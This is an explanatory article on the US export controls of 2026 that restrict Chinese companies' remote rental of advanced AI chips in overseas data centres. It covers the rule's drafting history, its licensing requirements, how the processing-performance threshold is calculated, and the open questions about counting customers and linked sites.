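# US Export Controls on Chinese Companies' Remote Access to AI Servers

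## How Chinese companies use American AI chips without importing them

US export controls on remote access limit how much computing power Chinese companies may rent on advanced American AI chips in someone else's data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set these limits in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

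The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AI developers need thousands of them because training a model takes so much computation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states the official concern that China will use models trained on these chips to improve weapons and surveillance systems. For four years the restrictions covered where a chip was sent and, from November 2023, which company received it, but they did not stop Chinese developers from using chips remotely.

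### A chip in Malaysia

In this invented but ordinary example, an American company designs AI chips, a factory in Taiwan makes them, and a manufacturer builds them into servers. A Malaysian-owned company buys the servers and installs them in a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur, where its own staff power, cool and repair them. A developer in Beijing then rents a few thousand of the chips for a fixed term. Its engineers send their program and training data to Malaysia over the network, the chips do the calculations, and the engineers copy the trained model, a large file of numbers, back to Beijing. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the Malaysian company can rent them to someone else when the contract ends.

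In this example, the Malaysian company both owns and operates the servers, and the Beijing developer both rents and uses them. In practice, more companies can share these roles. In a co-location centre, a landlord supplies the space, electricity and cooling for servers that another firm owns. A subsidiary in Singapore may sign the rental contract while engineers at its parent company in China do the training. Finding out whether a Chinese company is using a given chip may therefore require checking two or three contracts.

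Tan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives several examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, where customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years at a time.

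Rented chips are not suitable for every purpose. An autonomous weapon needs its chip on board, and a battlefield decision-support system may too. But Tan considers rented computing more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and analysing intelligence, which are among the uses the chip controls aim to prevent.

### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the bureau's 2009 description, the regulations cover most commercial items. Many of these are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications, but the EAR also covers purely commercial goods. Sellers can export most goods without BIS's permission, but for the rest they need a licence, which authorises a particular transaction.

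Whether a seller needs an export license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and what the recipient will do with it. A requirement based on the intended use is called an end-use control. These controls commonly apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the use, which under the EAR includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid them by declining to ask. BIS reviews each license application under a published policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case review.

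Three kinds of movement can trigger a licence requirement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines each of them in the regulations:

- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

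American law applies to the Taiwanese-made chip in the example because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule makes an item produced abroad subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. For advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, the rule covers shipments anywhere in the world. BIS does enforce its controls on foreign-made items. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for sending foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

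Shipping the chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore a reexport. If the Malaysian company sells the server to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, and if it ships the server to Shenzhen, that is another reexport. But when the developer in Beijing logs in, the chip doesn't cross a border or change owners.

The definition of in-country transfer comes closest to covering the rental, since it includes a change of end user even when the item does not move. BIS did not treat a new rental customer as a new end user, although one could argue that it is. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the bureau's position to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR.

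The EAR can treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing physical moves. But a renter that runs its own program on someone else's chip receives only the results of its calculations, not the chip's design or any controlled source code.

The original sale to Malaysia was also lawful. The controls of October 2022 applied to China, and BIS extended them a year later to further groups of countries that did not include Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have covered Malaysia, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. So until November 2026 a seller could in practice supply a Malaysian-owned operator without a licence. Because there was no licence, BIS could not use licence conditions to prohibit the operator from renting to Chinese customers.

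A separate control on supercomputers did not fill the gap, although a few thousand linked AI chips might well qualify as a supercomputer. The control's foreign direct product provision applies only to supercomputers in China or Macau, or on their way there.

### The headquarters requirement

Because the licence requirement in the 2022 controls depended on the destination, a Chinese company could also set up a subsidiary in a third country, buy the chips there and run them in its own data centre. BIS ended this with a rule published in October 2023. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The regulations list the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, which includes China. For these purposes, China includes Hong Kong.

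A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China is a covered company, wherever it operates. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so a firm in Singapore whose immediate owner is in Dubai is still covered if the Dubai firm belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen.

BIS has kept this requirement strict while loosening others. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case when the buyer was in China, but the rule that made this change keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies located elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore apply for H200 chips with some hope of success, while its subsidiary in Singapore could expect a refusal for the same chips.

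For about a year, it was also unclear whether the requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. In 2023, BIS had put the whole requirement, which depends on who receives the chips, in one section of the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into another section, as part of the new worldwide system. When BIS then said it would not enforce the new system, exporters could not tell whether it had also suspended the older requirement, a question the law firm Crowell & Moring raised.

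Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on the question of whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had used this doubt to buy Blackwell chips through their subsidiaries without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that sellers still need a licence to supply covered companies anywhere outside the United States. BIS reasons that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covers servers and other products containing the chips as well as the bare chips.

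Sellers therefore have to investigate who owns their customers. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advises that an exporter cannot rely on a customer's location in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, and has to identify the ultimate parent before shipping. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* points out that BIS could pursue unlicensed sales on a strict liability basis, meaning it would not have to prove that the seller meant to break the rules.

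The guidance was less strict about chips already in place. Until further notice, it did not require "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using or servicing them. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. BIS did not explain the allowance, but it may have been reluctant to shut down working data centres over purchases made during the year of confusion.

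### Buying and renting

These rules governed who could acquire a chip. Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore wanted a thousand Blackwell chips in the summer of 2026. If it ordered them for its own data centre, the seller needed a licence and would probably not get one. If it instead rented a thousand identical chips from a Singaporean operator, its engineers could train the same model without anyone needing a licence.

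| Transaction | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|
| A seller ships advanced AI chips to a data centre in China | Yes |
| A seller ships them to a Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia | Not in practice, since BIS did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| A seller ships them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes, since 17 November 2023 |
| The subsidiary rents chips from a Singaporean operator | No |
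| The Malaysian operator sends its chips on to China | Yes |

BIS now describes its control on remote access as a "logical extension" of the headquarters requirement, and the two Singapore transactions show why. A tenant has the computing power for the length of its contract, and that power is what the restrictions were meant to deny it. Ownership did still matter in some respects, because an owner can move its chips, resell them or keep using them after a quarrel with its supplier, while a tenant cannot.

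Tan notes that Chinese companies could also lawfully rent from data centres inside the United States, because a sale of chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if that company has a foreign parent. Much less information is available about this practice. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home.

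### Rental and smuggling

Renting chips and smuggling them are very different legally, although news reports often treat them as parts of one problem and both give Chinese developers computing power that the United States would rather they did not have. A smuggler delivers a chip without the licence the law requires for that recipient, usually by hiding the destination or the buyer. Sending the chip through a third country does not remove the licence requirement, because the EAR treats an export that merely transits a country as an export to its final destination.

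A February 2026 case shows how BIS handles indirect physical shipments, although it involved chip-making machines and a well-known American manufacturer rather than a smuggling ring. Applied Materials sent about $126 million of equipment to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company that it needed a licence to supply. It paid a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the maximum the statute allows.

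In an honest rental, by contrast, the chip stays with the buyer the seller named, and the operator can sign an open contract with its Chinese customer. Tan stresses that these arrangements were neither secret nor illicit. The harder cases concern who owns the operator. If a supposedly Malaysian cloud company secretly belongs to a group in Shenzhen, its purchase of advanced AI chips violates the headquarters requirement, even if every chip stays in Malaysia and the company only rents them out. From the outside, its data centre could look exactly like a lawful one.

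There is also some dispute about how much legal risk the lawful rentals carried. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave covered companies remote access. It advises operators to assess their enforcement risk, so a company that rented out chips in 2025 relying on the old advisory opinions may still need legal advice.

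## From the August 2026 draft to the November 2026 rule

When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it promised a much simpler replacement but did not issue one that year. In early 2026 the department tried a worldwide plan and dropped it within weeks. Reports of a narrower rule on rented chips first appeared in late August.

### The March 2026 plan

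Late in February 2026 Commerce sent other agencies a draft rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". A notice of it appeared on 26 February on the website of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations before departments issue them. A week later the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a document setting out the plan. Its demands rose with the number of chips a foreign buyer wanted:

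- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To escape it, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that prevented them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- A firm that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to the US government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from US export control officials.
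- For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the draft would have made companies seek permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, including sales to close allies, most of which the Biden administration had meant to exempt. Commerce said in a post on X that the new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. It described them as a way to formalise its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to invest in the United States in return for chips.

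Saif Khan, a former Biden national security official then at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the plan could help stop the diversion of chips to China. But Khan thought the licence requirements were far too broad, and worried that the administration wanted to use them as a bargaining tool against allies.

The Reuters account doesn't mention remote access. The plan would still have let BIS restrict rentals through licence conditions, but it is unknown whether BIS intended to do so.

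Commerce withdrew the draft on Friday 13 March. The government website recorded only the withdrawal and the end of the review, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with national security.

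Tom's Hardware's later article, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, from August, attributes the withdrawal to pushback from the American AI industry. Industry opposition may well have mattered, but Freifeld's report from the day of the withdrawal does not give it as the reason. The Tom's Hardware article also says that the government "revoked" the rule, although no rule was in force.

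Three days after the withdrawal, the International Trade Administration, another part of Commerce, launched the American AI Exports Program. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the programme and the failed rule were parallel initiatives, not successive steps.

Commerce tightened one part of the controls before the summer, with its 31 May guidance on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The guidance did not change the rules on rentals. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped during the year of uncertainty before the guidance.

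### What The Information reported in August

The technology news site The Information published the first account of a rule on renting AI servers. *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* describes a small group working on the rule in the weeks before publication. The article was out by 28 August, when The Information discussed it on its daily video programme with Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

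Tom's Hardware summarised the report the same day. Commerce was considering a control on Chinese companies' use of advanced AI servers in nearby countries not under the same restrictions as China, and the report named Thailand and Singapore. The department could share the rule with trade groups for comment as early as September. Its authority to issue such a rule was also in doubt, because a remote login moves no goods. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which would explicitly give the department that authority, but the Senate had not voted on it.

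All of this came from unnamed sources describing an unpublished draft. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026), published on 31 August, notes that the administration had neither announced nor proposed a rule.

Even so, some of what readers learned about the draft that week came from commentary. A Tom's Hardware headline described the draft as a "cut-down AI diffusion rule", and three days later Gear Live attributed the same description to The Information's original report, whose headline mentions only a rule to curb China's remote access to chips. The comparison can mislead because the AI Diffusion Rule set terms for chip sales to most of the world, whereas the reported draft concerned one group of customers and one way of using chips.

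Gear Live also inferred that an accusation against the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had prompted the draft. In July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling an American model, that is, of training its own model on the American one's outputs. He also said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers it reached through Thailand. Gear Live notes that nobody had adjudicated the accusation. The Information lists Moonshot among its article's keywords, so the company was probably part of the story.

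Gear Live was also openly guessing about the rule's scope. It said the rule might apply only to companies already on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign firms that need a licence for American goods, or might make every cloud provider check its customers. It thought the first real signal would be whether Commerce sent anything to trade groups.

There is no good evidence that BIS consulted industry in September. Neither its announcement of the finished rule nor the Associated Press's report on it mentions a consultation. Morrison Foerster writes that industry had generally anticipated some of the rule's revisions but not others, which would fit equally well with a limited consultation or with lawyers having read the news in August. BIS may have spoken privately with trade groups without anyone reporting it.

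BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has a formal chance to comment. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

### Megaspeed and the quarrel between Treasury and Commerce

In the second week of November, Commerce came under public attack for acting too slowly against Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. US officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

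Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive that week. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) connects the resignation to scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, identifies the executive as Alice Huang and reports that Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with her. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg passage that refers to an "alleged espionage scandal".

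Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, which put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick under pressure. Shortly before the rule came out, two people familiar with the process told The Information that Commerce was finalising it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* says that the move could help the department answer its critics.

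On 16 November, the day of the rule's release, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said of the disagreement, "I understand both sides of it".

Trump gave this explanation for the delay over Megaspeed. The Associated Press does not report him giving it for the remote access rule, although Beijing would dislike both measures. The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, so the timing doesn't suggest much fear of a quarrel.

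The scandal around Huang probably influenced the timing of the rule's release in November more than the decision to start work on it. Officials had been working on a remote access rule since at least August, more than eleven weeks before its release. The main suspicion about Megaspeed also concerns smuggling, while the new rule mainly covers rentals. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, which fairly describes the order of events.

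### Who wrote the rule

BIS normally drafts its own regulations and then collects comments from other departments, as Commerce did with the plan it withdrew in March. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a different account of this one. The announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's wording. The rule uses it for the chips that BIS had previously described in terms of AI or advanced computing.)

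A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury has its own powers, chiefly financial sanctions, but Commerce administers the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS has the licensing officers and the experience of applying them. It is also odd for an agency to say in a press release that others wrote its rule.

BIS did not explain why it included the line, and no other public source establishes the reason. Bessent and Lutnick were in open disagreement, so the line could have been meant to credit the Treasury or to make clear that BIS was not responsible for the contents.

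The line also seems hard to reconcile with The Information's report, only days earlier, that Commerce was finalising the rule. Both could be true, because Commerce had to issue the regulation whoever wrote it, and "finalising" might mean only legal checks and formatting. The Treasury and the National Security Council may also have taken over a Commerce draft at a late stage. The BIS statement does not mention the August draft, so it is not known whether the published text was based on it or replaced it.

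Commerce has to administer the rule, regardless of who wrote it. The Bureau of Industry and Security names Commerce as the department establishing the rule. Under the rule, the Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list of places with a high risk of diversion after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but does not have to consult the Treasury. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, also stresses how much discretion the rule gives Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whom Bessent had just accused of being slow.

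### The dates

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026 by filing the text for public inspection. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 19 November, and the rule took effect that day.

The BIS announcement is dated Sunday, 15 November, and says that BIS released the rule "today", but other evidence points to Monday, 16 November. Morrison Foerster gives that date for the filing, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), a statement issued that afternoon, also says that Commerce issued the rule "today". The Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, but under the rule's text it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, a difference that would have mattered to a supplier planning to ship on 17 November.

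### The reported draft and the published rule

The two can be compared only where the August reports were specific.

| | Reported in August | Published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Chinese companies | All covered companies, including those from Macau and the other Country Group D:5 countries |
| Where the servers are | Third countries without matching controls; Thailand and Singapore named | Data centres anywhere outside the United States |
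| Additional licences by country | None reported | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Who drafted it | A small group, with Commerce as the department responsible | The Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS |
| Comments from industry | Possibly from trade groups, from September | From anyone, for 60 days after publication |

The main purpose did not change, and both countries named in August are on the November list. The published rule also tightens the checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The August summaries did not include either measure, but both may have been in the draft, since a news report about remote access would have had little reason to mention them.

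The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will serve covered companies above a certain amount of computing power, so it regulates the shipment of chips rather than remote access to them. This design may be a response to the doubt about Commerce's authority, or the August draft may already have worked the same way. It is also impossible to say without the draft whether it had the same threshold, the same exemption for shopping and social media recommendation systems, or the same 90 days for existing data centres to obtain a licence.

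## How the rule on remote access works

The November rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but its control on remote access is in one new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides covered companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

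Under the rule, a developer in Beijing who logs in to a server abroad is still not receiving an export. The licence requirement applies to the chips used to provide remote access, either when someone ships them or when a data centre puts them to a new use. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

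### Who needs a licence, and for what

Suppose a Japanese data centre company has a client in Beijing that trains language models. The company orders 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a server manufacturer in Taiwan and tells the manufacturer that 1,500 are for the Beijing client. The shipment from Taiwan to Japan is a reexport, so the manufacturer, rather than the client, has to get the licence. (This example uses Japan because it is simpler than Malaysia, one of five countries that now have a separate licence requirement.)

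The EAR identifies controlled goods by classification numbers, and Morrison Foerster lists the ones the new section covers. The main two are 3A090, for the chips, and 4A090, for computers and other assemblies that contain them. The section also covers related entries for products that the EAR classifies mainly under another heading, such as encryption, and associated software and technology. It doesn't cover separately shipped high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers stack beside an AI processor.

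The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. In a footnote, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes the term to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The control covers chips that Chinese developers already rent, not only some future, more powerful technology.

The manufacturer needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. In this example it does, because the operator told it. If the operator had said nothing and the manufacturer had no reason to suspect a Chinese client, the shipment would not need a licence under this section. This test is more forgiving than the headquarters requirement, under which a seller can be liable for supplying a Chinese-owned buyer even if it didn't mean to break the rules. But under the EAR's definition of knowledge, BIS can infer awareness from a company's conscious disregard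 or wilful avoidance of the facts.

The relevant customers are the companies covered by the headquarters requirement, not all of which are Chinese. Johnson counts more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. His article mistakenly says the rule restricts shipments to data centres in those countries. The new control depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, so it can apply to a data centre in Osaka, Frankfurt or São Paulo.

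The rule also covers computing power that a Chinese company obtains through a third party, as 박 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24. So the Osaka operator could not avoid the requirement by renting the 1,500 chips to a Japanese reseller that it knows will rent them on to Beijing. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered company, so it probably applies when a contractor trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, even if nobody at the Chinese company logs in.

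BIS will review applications case by case, which is formally more lenient than its policy on purchases. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore wants to buy H200 chips, the seller faces a presumption of denial. If the subsidiary wants to rent them from an operator instead, the operator's supplier faces no such presumption. The difference may matter little in practice, since BIS can still refuse every application. Suppliers will have a better idea of how strict the review is once BIS makes its first decisions.

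The rule excuses companies with US headquarters from the five-country licences if the required reports are filed, but the Bureau of Industry and Security limits that exemption to those licences. An American cloud company that wanted to fill a data centre in Japan with chips for a large Chinese customer would still need a licence under section 744.24, just as its Japanese competitor would.

### How BIS measures computing power

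The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. Counting in TPP rather than in chips allows BIS to use one limit for products of very different speeds. The EAR defines the TPP of a chip as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip processes.

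An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip numbers that are zero, but these speeds don't count under the EAR.

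Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports a White House estimate from January 2025 that 26.9 million TPP was equivalent to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which also works out at about 15,800 TPP each. The AI Diffusion Rule set 26.9 million TPP as the limit for its small-order exemption. The threshold in the November rule is less than half that.

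Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. The same division for other Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds, shows how the number falls as chips improve:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200, a Blackwell chip | 36,000 | 330 |

An operator that rents 700 H100s to covered companies therefore provides about 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold, while one that rents them 800 provides about 12.6 million and exceeds it. The threshold applies to the computing power the covered companies get, not to the size of the data centre, so an operator with 10,000 H100s could still rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer.

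TPP doesn't account for a chip's memory. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP because their processors are equally fast, but the H200 has much more memory and can move data in and out of it faster, which makes it better at running large language models. A Chinese customer can still rent as many H200s as H100s before anyone needs a licence.

The large rentals that Tan describes are far above the threshold. If each chip had the TPP of a B200, INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would total about 83 million TPP, roughly seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 in the Japanese provider's data centres would total about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold.

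### What 760 chips can train

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to deny covered companies enough computing power to train or run advanced models, because such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Suppose a company just below the threshold rents 760 H100s for 90 days and uses them at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The 40 per cent figure is a reasonable assumption for a large training run, since the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

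Each H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The total is:

760 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model released in July 2025, is a useful comparison because Moonshot published enough information to estimate how much computation its training took. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and the model uses 32 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to process each one. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter used, so the main training run needed about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. It would have taken nearly four months on 760 H100s.

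A calculation based on DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, gives a similar answer by a different method. DeepSeek reported that training the model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. That is about five months of work for 760 chips.

So a company below the threshold could train a model on the scale of China's best from 2025, if it could wait several months. Models from late 2026 probably take more computing power to train, although Moonshot's later Kimi K3 can't be compared without figures for its training. These estimates also cover only the final training run. Developers use a great deal of computing power on experiments beforehand and need more to run the model for users afterwards. A company with access to only 760 H100s would struggle to keep up with competitors that have tens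 of thousands.

TPP is also a rate, so it doesn't depend on how long the customer rents the chips. If the company in this example kept its 760 H100s for a year, it could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the estimate for Kimi K2, without raising its score. A customer that rented 1,000 chips for a weekend would score above the threshold, even though it could perform far fewer operations.

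### One customer or all of them

The threshold would be much stricter if it applied to all of a data centre's covered customers together rather than to each one separately. Suppose the Osaka operator has five unrelated Chinese customers that each rent 200 H100s. Each customer gets about 3.2 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they get 15.8 million.

Published descriptions of the rule don't make clear whether computing power is counted for each company separately or for several companies together. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a data centre that provides significant computing power to "an entity" with a headquarters in one of the listed places, and Wiley also uses the singular. But the bureau's summary of the rule refers to "companies", as does Morrison Foerster. 박 writes of adding up the computing power supplied to the companies concerned through one or more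 linked data centres, but the Korean noun could equally mean a single company. The word "aggregate" doesn't help much, because it may only mean adding up the chips.

The rule's purpose gives some support to counting each customer separately. Five unrelated companies with 200 chips each can't train the model that one company could train with 1,000. But a strict count by company would invite a large Chinese group to split its order among five subsidiaries, each legally separate. BIS could answer that all five were obtaining the computing power "for" their parent, but a combined count would avoid the argument.

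BIS has not clarified whether an operator must count the computing power used by its covered customers together or separately. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method for adding up computing power key issues for industry to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. That advice fits a combined count at least as well as a separate one. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would have to add up the computing power used by all its covered customers.

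### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below it just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that operate as one, pooling their resources, sharing work and keeping copies of the same data. They can be connected by "digital links". If the Osaka operator has a second site in Kobe that is linked to the first in this way, and rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each, the customer has access to 800 and the operator is over the threshold.

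Counting the sites together makes sense because a customer may be able to use them together. Developers can split a training run between data centres if the connection is good enough. Running a finished model for users is even easier to split, since each site can answer different requests. Large cloud providers often group several nearby data centres into one region, where customers can move work and data between sites. Many of these regions would probably meet the definition.

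However, two sites with the same owner aren't necessarily linked. Almost every data centre has an internet connection, so "digital links" can't sensibly mean any connection. An operator could run its Osaka and Kobe sites as separate businesses, with no shared storage and no way to move a customer's work between them, and argue that each has its own limit of 12 million TPP. It would lose some efficiency.

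The rule is less clear when the customer links the data centres. A developer might rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and connect all 1,400 with its own software to train one model. BIS could argue that the developer had linked the two data centres, but one operator might not know about the other, and a chip supplier would be even less likely to know.

### When a data centre changes its use

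The rule also applies after delivery, because a supplier can only judge a sale by what it knows at the time, and a data centre may use its chips for five years or more and change its customers many times. If a data centre abroad later provides covered companies with more computing power than the threshold allows, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence.

Suppose the Osaka operator had bought its 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, and the manufacturer had lawfully shipped them without a licence. A year later, a Japanese carmaker ends its contract for 1,000 of the chips, and a Chinese company wants to rent them. The chips would stay where they are, but their end use would change to one that requires a licence. The EAR already treated a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, and the new section applies that idea to rentals. The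 operator, which may never have dealt with BIS before, has to apply for the licence.

Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to anyone who holds the chips, even a company that took no part in the original sale. A company that buys a second-hand data centre, or takes one over from a bankrupt owner, therefore has to check its customers just as the first owner did.

A small extension can also put a whole arrangement over the threshold, for example if a Chinese customer with 700 H100s asks for another 100. If a Shenzhen group buys a Singaporean customer that already rents 1,000 chips, the customer immediately becomes a covered company. The operator would probably then need a licence to keep serving it, even without signing a new contract or supplying more chips. Operators would benefit from requiring customers to report any change of ownership.

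Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the control either. Under the EAR's "de minimis" provisions, a foreign-made product is often free of American control if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25 per cent. Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24 has no such threshold. Once anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the prohibited use, the control still covers a US-origin item inside a larger foreign-made system.

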